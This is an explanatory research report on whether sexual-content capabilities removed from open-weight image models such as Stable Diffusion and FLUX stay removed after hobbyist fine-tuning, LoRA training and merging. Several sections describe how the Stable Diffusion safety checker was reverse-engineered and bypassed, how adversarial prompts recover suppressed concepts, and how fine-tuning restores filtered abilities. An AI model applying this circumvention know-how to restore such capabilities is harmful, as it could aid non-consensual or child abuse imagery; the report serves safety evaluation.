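# Do capabilities removed from open-weight image models stay removed after community fine-tuning?

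## How open image models are built, altered and shared

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Since August 2022, anyone with a good enough graphics card has been able to download one, run it at home and change it, and many people now do so as a hobby. Some developers have tried to leave an ability out of their models, mostly the ability to make sexual images, either by keeping such images out of the training data or by training the ability away afterwards. Hobbyists then download the model and train it further on whatever they like. Whether the ability stays out depends on how these models work and what people do to them.

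### From noise to picture

Most of the models in this report use latent diffusion, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) named in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A text encoder converts the written description (the prompt) into numbers. A denoising network generates the image in a compressed form, called the latent, and an autoencoder translates between this form and ordinary pictures.

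The compression is meant to save money. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre graphics processor. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, says the encoder in version 2.1 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 numbers, while its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer.

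To train the denoising network, developers take a captioned picture, compress it, add a random amount of noise, and have the network predict the noise from the spoiled latent and the caption. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this error as small as possible on average:

error = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the latent at noise level t, y is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the prediction made by a network with weights θ.

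To make a new picture, the program starts with a latent of pure random noise. The same network predicts which part of the latent is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes some of that noise and feeds the result back in. After dozens of rounds the latent is coherent, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into pixels in one pass.

An image model's capabilities are spread across millions or billions of weights, most of them in the denoising network, so a developer can't remove a subject by deleting it from a list. Removing a capability requires changing those weights, and any later training changes them again.

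Developers have since replaced the parts with bigger ones, though the 2021 design is still recognisable. The original denoising network was a U-Net, a type of network built for images. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux instead use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a model that uses a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to process the prompt. A transformer then generates the image by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and a retrained autoencoder handles the compression.

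### What it means to release the weights

With a closed model, users send prompts to the developer's servers and get pictures back, so the developer can inspect both. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, distinguish the two by oversight, because users can run and modify an open model on a local machine without the developer watching. The download is not very large. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described "a single file" of a few gigabytes, which needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that Stability AI, unlike OpenAI with its closed DALL-E, "released the whole thing".

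Safeguards outside the weights work poorly for openly shared models. Stable Diffusion 1 came with an external filter that checked finished pictures and blocked sexual ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who had downloaded the model could trivially switch the filter off, and that nobody can realistically enforce terms of use on a file on a stranger's computer. Removing the ability itself is appealing because a restriction has to be in the weights to stay with the model when it is shared.

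Developers who release a model's weights do not necessarily disclose its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records downloadable weights for FLUX.2 [dev], behind a gate, but no list of training data sources. The gate for the older FLUX.1 [dev] is a form on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* page, where visitors share contact details and accept a licence and a use policy. Outsiders usually have to rely on developers' accounts of what they filtered out, or test the model and guess.

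### How people alter a model

The base model is the model its developer released, and a derivative is anything others make from it. Hobbyists make derivatives in a few ways, which differ in cost and in how much they change the weights.

Full fine-tuning, the most thorough way to alter a model, continues the original training on a new set of captioned pictures and can change every weight. It produces a complete new model as large as the original, so it is expensive to run and the results are bulky to share.

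DreamBooth is a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular subject, such as somebody's own dog. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on three to five pictures of the subject, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of text that had almost no meaning for the model beforehand. After training, a user can put [V] in a prompt to get pictures of that dog in new settings, such as in front of the Acropolis. People who compared the results with those of a rival method, which learns a new word but leaves the model unchanged, preferred DreamBooth's likenesses in 68% of cases and the rival's in 22%.

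Ruiz and colleagues also found that as the model learned the one dog, it slowly forgot how to draw dogs in general, and its pictures became less varied. To counter this, they added pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated to the training images. Training on one subject can unintentionally affect others, and it might also affect whether a removed ability stays removed.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheap option and the most important one for hobbyists. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a fairly simple change to each layer. A layer is, for the most part, a rectangular grid of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two much thinner grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

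W' = W + BA

A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. In a LoRA of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so together they have 131,072, or 0.78% as many as the layer has. The rank limits how complex the change to the layer can be. B is all zeros when training begins, so the product BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

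For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because the change is simply added to the weights, it is as easy to remove as to apply. A user can load a LoRA for one picture, swap it for a different LoRA, or merge it into the weights permanently.

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their language tests. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), however, describes LoRA as often falling short of full fine-tuning, while preserving more of what the model had already learned. If this also holds for image models, an experiment in which a removed capability stays removed after LoRA training has tested the removal only against the weaker method.

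Merging involves no training at all. The simplest version takes two models of the same architecture, normally descendants of the same base model, and averages them weight by weight:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. If a given weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, then λ = 0.5 gives 0.4 and λ = 0.75 gives 0.3. It is a little surprising that this produces a working model, but it does. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, report that for some time the most popular Stable Diffusion models were enthusiasts' merges, ahead of both the base models and the individual fine-tunes. Researchers have built cleverer recipes since, but according to *Model Merging* (2026) naive averaging is still what people use in practice for diffusion models.

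Merging may make removals less durable. If one hobbyist has trained a removed ability back into a derivative model, someone else can try to merge that derivative into another model without having any training images or knowing how the first person restored the ability.

### The main models and where people share them

Most of the open image models in which researchers have studied capability removal come from two developers. Stability AI published the Stable Diffusion series. Black Forest Labs, a Freiburg company launched in 2024 by people who had worked on earlier open models, publishes the FLUX series.

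- Stable Diffusion 1 came out on 22 August 2022, by Willison's account.
- Stable Diffusion 2 followed in November 2022 with a new text encoder and, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* states, training data filtered to remove adult content.
- Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) reached version 1.0 on 26 July 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI launches text-to-image model* (2023).
- Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 2 billion parameters, arrived on 12 June 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases SD3 Medium, its ‘most advanced’ text-to-image generating AI model* (2024) reported.
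- FLUX.1 appeared on 1 August 2024, when Black Forest Labs (2024) put two 12-billion-parameter versions, [dev] and [schnell], up for download.
- FLUX.2 dates from 25 November 2025, and its open-weight [dev] version has 32 billion parameters.

Black Forest Labs has since announced the open weights of a 5.6-billion-parameter FLUX model, on 15 October 2026 (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). It offers the newer FLUX 3.1 Image through its own servers, and provides the weights to companies that take out a licence (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

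Developers want people to fine-tune these models, and the ability to do so is a selling point. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* advertised that making custom LoRAs had become easier and that the model should run on home graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. FLUX 3 Image Klein includes a base version built for fine-tuning, and common tools supported LoRA training for it from the first day. So a developer who removes a capability is usually trying to prevent fine-tuning that would restore it, while still encouraging all other fine-tuning.

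Derivatives circulate mainly through two websites, Hugging Face and Civitai. Hugging Face is a general repository for AI models. Hawkins and colleagues report that it holds more than 1.2 million models, over 50,000 of which generate images from text. Civitai, which opened in November 2022, caters to image hobbyists. Hawkins and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion there. Each site has its own rules on sexual material. Kamachee and colleagues describe a loop in which a developer uploads a base model, modifiers download it and upload their versions, and other modifiers start from those. A popular derivative may therefore be several steps removed from the developer's original release.

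### Why sexual content is the test case

Researchers have tried to erase artists' styles and everyday objects from image models, but sexual content is a better test of whether removal lasts. Developers have tried to remove it from models they released, and many hobbyists wanted it back. We learn little about how strong a removal is if nobody tries to undo it. People who make sexual derivatives also tend to publish them under descriptive names, so outsiders can count them.

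Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 reasonably popular derivatives on the two sites and used their names to judge which ones were intended for sexual images. They found 411 among 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives (3.7%) and 208 among 4,358 Flux derivatives (4.8%). These models had a larger share of monthly downloads on Hugging Face, at 9.3% for the Stable Diffusion derivatives in the sample and 12.6% for the Flux derivatives. These figures are probably undercounts, since a general-purpose derivative may be able to generate nudity even if its name doesn't indicate it.

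Such numbers combine three kinds of content. NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means nude or sexual content of any kind, and much of it is lawful adult material showing people who do not exist. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a separate category, and making or possessing it is a crime in most countries. A developer who does not object to adult nudity may still remove a model's ability to generate it, because a model that cannot draw naked bodies is poorly suited to making NCII or CSAM.

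Making NCII requires a model that can draw both sexual content and a particular person. DreamBooth and LoRA can teach a model someone's likeness from a few photographs, and developers remove sexual content to try to take away the other ability. The two abilities often come in separate files. In the same sample, Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,081 derivatives as deepfake models, meaning that they target an identifiable person, and only 257 of these also counted as sexual. That figure may understate how many are used to make NCII. Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to choose innocent names, and users can combine a likeness from one file with sexual content from another on their own computers, where surveys won't detect it.

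Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the CyberTipline of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports also cover grooming guides and "nudify" apps, so the totals don't measure CSAM alone.

Kamachee and colleagues, who count video models, state their assumption that a model's general use for NSFW content is an informative guide to its use for NCII. That seems fair for judging whether an ability has come back, since the same ability produces both lawful and unlawful pictures. NSFW use is a much weaker measure of how much abuse takes place. A thousand people who download an adult model might all generate nudes of imaginary people, or an unknown number of them might generate nudes of their classmates.

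## What it means for a capability to be removed, and to come back

A developer who announces that a model cannot make sexual images may have used one of three methods. Data filtering keeps such images out of the training set, so that the model should never learn to draw them. Suppression lets the model learn to draw them, then changes its weights until it stops doing so. An external filter is a separate program that blocks prompts or pictures and leaves the weights unchanged. An ordinary request produces no sexual image in any of these cases, but the differences matter once other people have the weights.

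### Three kinds of removal

Drawing Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character from November 2022, is the clearest example of an ability that a model never learned. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is slightly older than the character, so its training images can't have included it. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) prompted the model with Sprigatito's name and with 20 written descriptions, repeating the requests five times, and it never produced the character. They treated the model as if a perfect data filter had removed every image of Sprigatito, then tested whether fine-tuning could teach the model to draw it.

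In practice, a developer has to find the unwanted images among millions or billions, usually with automatic detectors that miss some. Even a filter that catches every unwanted image may not stop the model from drawing what those images show. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still end up with a model that draws something very like him, because these models generalise beyond the exact pictures they trained on.

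Suppression starts with a model that already has the ability. Stable Diffusion v1-1's training data "contains adult material", according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the university research group that published the first Stable Diffusion weights. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard method for suppressing such a concept, which retrains the network to treat the forbidden words roughly like a blank prompt.

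One can test whether a suppressed ability is gone by trying unusual prompts. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) includes such a test on an everyday object. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the object for 86% of plain prompts. After suppression with the method of Gandikota and colleagues, it did so for only 16%, but the rate rose to as much as 68% when an automated search chose the prompts. The weights were the same in both tests of the suppressed model, so the model could still draw the object, and the suppression had mostly blocked the usual way of asking for it. A later method, AdvUnlearn, suppressed the object much more strongly, with rates of 0% on plain prompts and at most 8% on searched ones. Still, one can't tell from a low score whether the ability is gone or just harder to reach.

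The external filter on Stable Diffusion 1 is called the safety checker. Nobody had documented how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, pieced it together from the public code. The model first makes the whole picture. The checker then runs the picture through CLIP, a separate network that turns both images and text into lists of numbers, with a picture and a fitting caption ending up close together. It compares the picture's list with the stored lists for 17 concepts, and blacks the picture out if, for any one of them,

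cos(picture, concept) > threshold for that concept

The cosine on the left is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If a picture comes close to any of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the checker becomes stricter by lowering the thresholds for the other 17.

The developers published the numbers representing the filter's 17 concepts but not the words behind them. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor to the model's page, wrote that the words were kept secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, but the developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the 17 exactly. All 17 were about sex or nudity, so the filter ignored violence and gore.

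This procedure changes what users see but not what the image model can generate. On its page for version 1.4, CompVis keeps the checker in its own folder, with a separate weight file of 1.22 gigabytes. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added the checker to the code three days before the public release, after an earlier release to researchers that didn't have one.

A black square from the safety filter isn't good evidence of what the model has drawn. Boykis (2022) got one instead of a picture of a dolphin. In a test by Rando and colleagues, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz took his place. Finding out whether Stable Diffusion 1 can draw nudity requires looking at its unfiltered pictures or its training data.

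Researchers classify these methods differently. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" only for training without the data, while their "suppression" also includes output filters. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own model, since users can't access the weights or the filter. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) instead separates techniques that modify the model from filters that leave it unchanged. This division suits downloadable models better, since the weights can be used without the filter.

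The kind of removal also affects how a capability can return. Relearning means someone deliberately trains the model on examples of the missing concept, which is possible in principle after either filtering or suppression. Resurgence means a suppressed concept returns unintentionally after training on something unrelated. A concept the model never learned cannot resurge, because the weights contain nothing to uncover. Persistence is how far a removal survives later fine-tuning. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppression research has concentrated on whether the concept disappears and whether everything else still works, and has paid little attention to persistence.

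### Why filtering the forbidden combination is not enough

Data filtering means leaving the kinds of pictures a model must not make out of its training data. The model may still be able to make them, because image models can combine things they have only seen apart. This ability is called composition, and people rely on it when they ask for an armchair shaped like an avocado.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied composition using pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, eight combinations in all. They trained a diffusion model on four of these, leaving out the small blue triangle and the three combinations that differ from it in only one property. After about 20 passes through the training data, the model began to draw those three, which were the closest to what it had seen. After about 40, it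 rather suddenly began to draw small blue triangles too.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the suddenness to the way success rates multiply. To draw a small blue triangle, the model has to get the size, colour and shape right. Suppose it gets the size and shape right 95% of the time each, but the colour only 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. If its colour accuracy also rises to 95%, the overall rate jumps to 86%. A model can therefore fail at the combination most of the time even when it is weak on only one attribute.

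Okawa and colleagues caution that findings from toy data may not carry over to large models, and large models do sometimes fail at composition. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could recolour lizards and goldfish, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. The CompVis model card lists "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example of what version 1 does badly. Fine-tuning doesn't always fix such failures. With one deliberately awkward training set, the toy model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles. When Okawa and colleagues trained it further on the missing combinations, it kept making the mistake or lost other things it had learned. Composition can therefore fail, but a developer can't rely on it failing for the capability they removed.

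The stakes are highest for child sexual abuse material. The US definition that Creţu and colleagues use has two parts, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18. Training on ordinary family photographs and adult pornography exposes a model to both, even if its developer deleted every abusive image. For this reason, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-safety organisation Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human, advises people who train open models to make "best efforts" to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It acknowledges that when and how models combine separate attributes is still an open research question. Thorn's 2025 progress report, *Safety by Design*, says that removing the abusive material alone "isn't enough". Stability AI, which develops open models, has committed to keeping images of children separate from adult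 sexual content in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*.

A developer who follows this advice still has to choose which part to leave out. Leaving out all people would cover both children and sexual content, but Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier team that did this and ended up with a model that could not produce any person at all, which few users would want. Leaving out either children or sexual content also breaks up the combination, and the model loses less. Creţu and colleagues left out children in their experiments because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Stability AI instead filtered out adult content for Stable Diffusion 2.

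Either choice leaves the other half of the combination in the model. Removing one half may be enough to stop someone who can only type prompts. It protects less once the weights are public, because anyone who fine-tunes the missing half back in may also get the combination without training on it.

Filters may not need to be perfect. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of pictures that showed a given property, and found that the model learned colour from about 10 examples but needed more before it could change shapes. They suggest that a developer might only have to keep the number of examples of a concept below some threshold. But nobody can determine that threshold for a real concept in a dataset of billions, and a concept that stays below it during the original training may rise above it once someone fine-tunes the model.

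### Recoverable, recovered and adopted

People who say a removed ability "came back" can also mean three things. The ability is recoverable if someone could restore it with realistic effort, recovered if someone has restored it at a quality others can check, and adopted if many people use the result.

Suppose a developer filters all nudity out of the training data for two models, one small and one large. A university lab fine-tunes the small model and gets a recognisable nude in one try out of five, usually with extra fingers. The ability has been recovered in the small model, though at low quality. Nobody has tried the large model, which needs more expensive hardware. The lab's result is decent evidence that the ability is recoverable there too, but that is a prediction until someone tests it.

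A year later, a hobbyist restores the ability in the large model at high quality and posts the file. Only forty people download it, because an older model already does the job, so the recovered ability is barely adopted. Meanwhile, someone else merges the lab's clumsy version of the small model into a portrait model, which 200,000 people download because they like how it draws faces. They now have the ability on their computers, though they may not know it. Whether this counts as adoption depends on whether one cares about use or availability.

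At this point the developer could truthfully say that hardly anyone makes sexual images with the large model, and a critic could truthfully reply that the removal failed the first time anyone seriously tested it. The developer would be talking about adoption, and the critic about whether the ability was recoverable. People can adopt an ability only after someone has recovered it, and recovering it proves that it was recoverable. But an ability can be recoverable before anyone recovers it, and it can be recovered without many people using it.

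### The security game

Creţu and colleagues propose a way to measure how recoverable an ability is. They borrow it from cryptography, where researchers define a game between an attacker and a system and work out how likely the attacker is to win. A round of their game goes like this:

1. The attacker alters the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, or leaves it alone.
2. The attacker picks a prompt and some starting noise.
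3. The model generates one image.
4. A judge decides whether the image shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

The game's winning condition can also include image quality. An attacker who wants a photorealistic picture, or one of a particular person, wins only if the image also meets that requirement.

Since no one can test every possible prompt, Creţu and colleagues ask how long a given attacker would need. The model is secure against that attacker if

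t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time to alter the model, t₂ is the time to generate and judge one image, and Q is the number of tries that give a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer chooses t_max, the length of time the model should withstand these attempts. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example.

Q depends on the success rate of a single try, r. If the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so Q is the smallest n for which

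1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With a success rate of 23%, an attacker has a 94.4% chance of at least one success in 11 tries and a 95.7% chance in 12, so Q is 12. At 22%, 12 tries give only a 94.9% chance, so Q is 13. The table shows how Q grows as the success rate falls, and how long Q tries would take at ten seconds each, a figure invented for illustration.

| Success rate per try | Tries needed (Q) | Time at ten seconds per try |
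|---|---|---|
| 23% | 12 | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | about 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | about 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 8 hours |

Making success rarer does little to protect an open-weight model, because its users can generate as many images as they like. Even if the model failed 999 times out of 1,000, a patient attacker would need only one night to succeed. Creţu and colleagues say that defences for such models should instead aim to raise t₁ until altering the model successfully takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. The methods they consider for altering a model take less than an hour on cheap rented hardware. Sharing lowers the barrier further, because only one person has to spend t₁, and everyone else needs only the time it takes to download the finished derivative.

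A high Q means only that the alterations and prompts in the test did badly, and somebody else may think of better ones. Small samples also make Q uncertain. If a tester makes 100 images and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, which gives a Q of only 99. At that rate, 100 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20.

Assuming that tries are independent is also a simplification. An average success rate of 5% could come from 20 prompts that each work 5% of the time, or from one prompt that always works and 19 that never do. In the second case, an attacker who has found the working prompt succeeds on every try, while one who keeps repeating any of the others never succeeds.

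The reliance on human raters is a further source of doubt. Testing with real abuse material would be illegal, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people whether each picture showed one. The raters sometimes disagreed. Creţu and colleagues accept that real abuse material is more complex than their substitute, and that a model may be better at generating one than the other. They think the number of tries can show that a defence has failed, but doubt that it could ever show that one has succeeded, because determined offenders may have plenty of computing power and be willing to wait for days.

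### Attack success rates

Papers on suppression mostly report an attack success rate. *EGLOCE* (2026) defines it, for nudity, as the fraction of adversarial prompts that still produce nude content. An adversarial prompt is one that a person, or more often a program, has designed to get around the suppression. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports both this rate and an erasure rate, the share of images in which the concept is absent.

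Most of these tests attack the suppressed model as its makers left it. A low rate then shows that the model resists clever prompts, but doesn't show what happens after fine-tuning. To test persistence, Li and colleagues measure the suppressed model's rate, fine-tune the model on something unrelated, and measure the rate again. If the rate rose from 4% to 40%, for example, the suppression would have lost much of its effect even though nobody was trying to undo it.

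An attack success rate can differ greatly from the r of the security game, because an automated attack may try many variations before it records one success or failure. If each variation has a 5% chance of working, an attack that makes up to 59 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. The same model could therefore score 5% in a paper that counts each attempt and 95% in one that counts the whole attack.

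The rate also depends on what counts as nudity. Researchers usually use NudeNet to decide this, a program that detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* both count any detection that scores above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) requires a score of 0.6, but its list of nude body parts includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone in sandals could count as a failure to suppress nudity.

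*VisualErase* (2026) shows how much the choice of evaluation can matter. NudeNet alone, with a threshold of 0.45, flagged nudity from the suppressed model in 19.5% of cases under one attack and 30.5% under another. A stricter evaluation, which checked for recognisable explicit anatomy, found none in either set. NudeNet had flagged things like skin-coloured shapes and censored pictures. Detectors can also miss nudity, and a yes-or-no detection doesn't measure image quality. Comparing attack success rates across papers therefore makes little sense. A comparison within one paper, with the same prompts and detector before and after fine-tuning, is much more informative.

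### Counting derivatives

For the remaining measure, researchers count the derivatives that advertise the removed ability, and their downloads, as Hawkins and colleagues did. This is the only measure that bears directly on adoption, and it shows whether people outside the laboratory tried to restore the ability, which experiments can't.

Such counts leave out the general-purpose derivatives whose names don't indicate what they can produce, files that people keep to themselves or share privately, and models that sites have already taken down. Thorn reports, using figures the companies supplied, that within a year platforms removed hundreds of models built to make child abuse imagery. A survey done after such removals would find fewer models than people had made, and copies of the removed models may still be in use.

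Download counts are only a rough guide to how much a model is used. The page for Stable Diffusion 1.1, the earliest of the version 1 models, shows 69,003 downloads in one month, but not how many people downloaded it or why. A person may download the file several times, or download it once and generate images for years.

A derivative's name is also a claim by its uploader. A derivative advertised as restoring an ability may do it badly, and counting derivatives won't show this unless someone also runs the files and looks at the images.

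A count of derivatives can show that an ability came back only if the base model lacked it. Thousands of sexual derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1 are evidence of demand, but not of a failed removal, because that model had learned from adult material and its developers had only added a separate checker. A low count is just as hard to interpret, since hobbyists may have tried to restore the ability and failed, or may have avoided the model because it was slow, expensive to run or poor at drawing people in general.

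## Filtered training data in practice: Stable Diffusion 2 and its successors

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known attempt to keep sexual images out of an open image model by filtering its training data. Stability AI released it on 24 November 2022, three months after version 1, which was trained partly on adult material and had only an external filter. Version 2 was meant to be unable to generate sexual images, but many people in its large hobbyist community wanted that ability. Kamachee and colleagues call the model a "notable empirical success story" for data filtering. Hobbyists did mostly avoid it, but the missing nudity was only one of several reasons.

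### The filter and the reason for it

The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images from the web. LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, had also built a classifier that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a picture is to be unsafe. According to its model card, Stability AI dropped every picture that scored above 0.1. It then trained the denoising network on the rest for 1.4 million steps, starting from scratch rather than from version 1's weights.

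A threshold of 0.1 is very cautious. If the classifier scored a beach photograph 0.3, a painted nude 0.7 and a pornographic photograph 0.99 (invented scores), the filter would remove all three, even though the classifier rated the beach photograph as probably harmless. A threshold of 0.98 would remove only the pornographic photograph.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave child protection as the reason for the filtering. In a Discord message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque wrote that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." Mostaque added that none of the critics had explained why anyone should publish a model with both.

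Mostaque also told the critics that they could fine-tune the model on NSFW content themselves. According to The Decoder, he thought that removing something from a trained model was hard and adding it was much easier, and he compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base whose toppings the community would choose. So Stability AI did not present the filter as resistant to deliberate fine-tuning.

The filter was meant to keep a single model from being able to generate both children and sexual content. Version 2 could still generate images of children, so fine-tuning it on sexual content could restore that combination. The filter did mean that Stability AI was not itself distributing a model with both capabilities, and that people who wanted one had to do some work. Whether that protects anyone depends on how much work it takes and what else they can download.

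The filter probably didn't remove the ability completely either. Stability AI's documentation says the company filtered the data to "partially mitigate" the adult, violent and sexual content in LAION-5B. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, one user who had expected the model to be safe reported that producing NSFW content with it was "trivial". A Forbes article from a year later, carried in the AI Incident Database, says that versions of Stable Diffusion other than 1.5 also have some ability to produce explicit material. One forum post is weak evidence, and "NSFW" can mean anything from mildly revealing to explicit images. Still, if a derivative of version 2 can generate nudity, some of that ability may come from material the filter missed.

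### What the filter did to pictures of people

Automatic filters miss some sexual images and throw out some harmless ones (false positives). Version 2.0 had a serious problem with false positives. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The model was better than its predecessor at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to generate a decent image of a person.

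Creative Bloq quoted one user who complained that the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting" and another who said that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model (gamers' slang for weakening something on purpose).

Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, released on 7 December 2022, thirteen days after 2.0. It raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 and trained the existing model further instead of starting again. According to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, the smaller of the two 2.1 models was trained for 220,000 extra steps, about 16% as many as in the original training. Stability AI said that 2.1 produced better anatomy and hands.

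In effect, Stability AI had used fine-tuning to restore the ability to draw ordinary people, which its own filter had weakened. Version 2.0 had never entirely lost this ability, and the company had far more computing power than a hobbyist. Even so, this is a small demonstration that a gap left by filtering can be narrowed with much less training than the model originally needed.

Stability AI also said that the looser filter "still stripped out adult content". This claim is harder to judge, because the company did not say how much sexual material remained. With a threshold of 0.98, a picture that the classifier scores at 0.97 stays in the training set, so the filter catches nearly all pornography only if nearly all of it scores above 0.98. Version 2.0 is therefore the cleaner test of filtering, but the best-documented derivatives start from 2.1.

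### What hobbyists did next

Unstable Diffusion, a hobbyist community devoted to AI-generated pornography, started a Kickstarter campaign in December 2022 to fund a replacement model. According to Kotaku Australia, the group complained in its pitch that the last company to release open image models had given in to investors and put out a "heavily neutered version" of its earlier model. CBR's *Kickstarter bans project involving AI generated art* reports that the campaign raised $56,177 from 867 backers.

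GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* quotes the group as saying that $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million images, roughly 25 million each of anime and cosplay pictures, artworks and photographs. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion had cost about $600,000 to train, so the budget suggests a large fine-tune rather than a new model. Mostaque had described a choice between removing children and removing NSFW content from the training data. Stability AI removed NSFW content, while the group planned to exclude all children.

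Kickstarter suspended the campaign before the end of December, after protests from artists, and the backers got their money back. TechCrunch reported soon afterwards that Unstable Diffusion had raised more than $15,000 through its own website. This is good evidence that people wanted the ability back and would pay for it, but not that anyone restored it. The campaign also promised a model that would handle human anatomy better, so it was at least partly selling a remedy for the false positives.

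The best-documented large fine-tunes of version 2 belong to Waifu Diffusion, a series of hobbyist models for drawing anime characters. In *Waifu Diffusion 1.4 Overview*, harubaru, one of its developers, planned to build the next release on version 1, training first on 10 to 20 million anime-style images and then on the best-looking ones, an estimated 1 million. The finished model was instead a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 2.1, according to a comment posted under the plan on 4 January 2023, which links to the model. The model's public revision history, in hakurei (2022), *waifu-diffusion-v1-4*, shows an update to its description on 31 December.

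A hobby group published a substantial derivative of version 2.1 within 28 days of the base model's release. The data sizes are less certain because they come from a plan for a different base model, and the developers may have used fewer images than planned.

Waifu Diffusion 1.5 followed in early 2023. Cafe AI's *Japanese Release Notes* for the first beta say that the developers fine-tuned it "directly" from version 2.1 on anime and real-life images, and recommend it as a starting point for other people's LoRAs. They don't say how many images were used or whether any were sexual. But they treat censorship bars and blurring as defects that users should steer the model away from, which suggests that the training set included censored sexual pictures, and perhaps uncensored ones too. Hugging Face's *Waifu Diffusion* page shows that the developers last updated the first beta on 16 February 2023,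 the second on 4 March and the third on 12 October, so each may have been released earlier.

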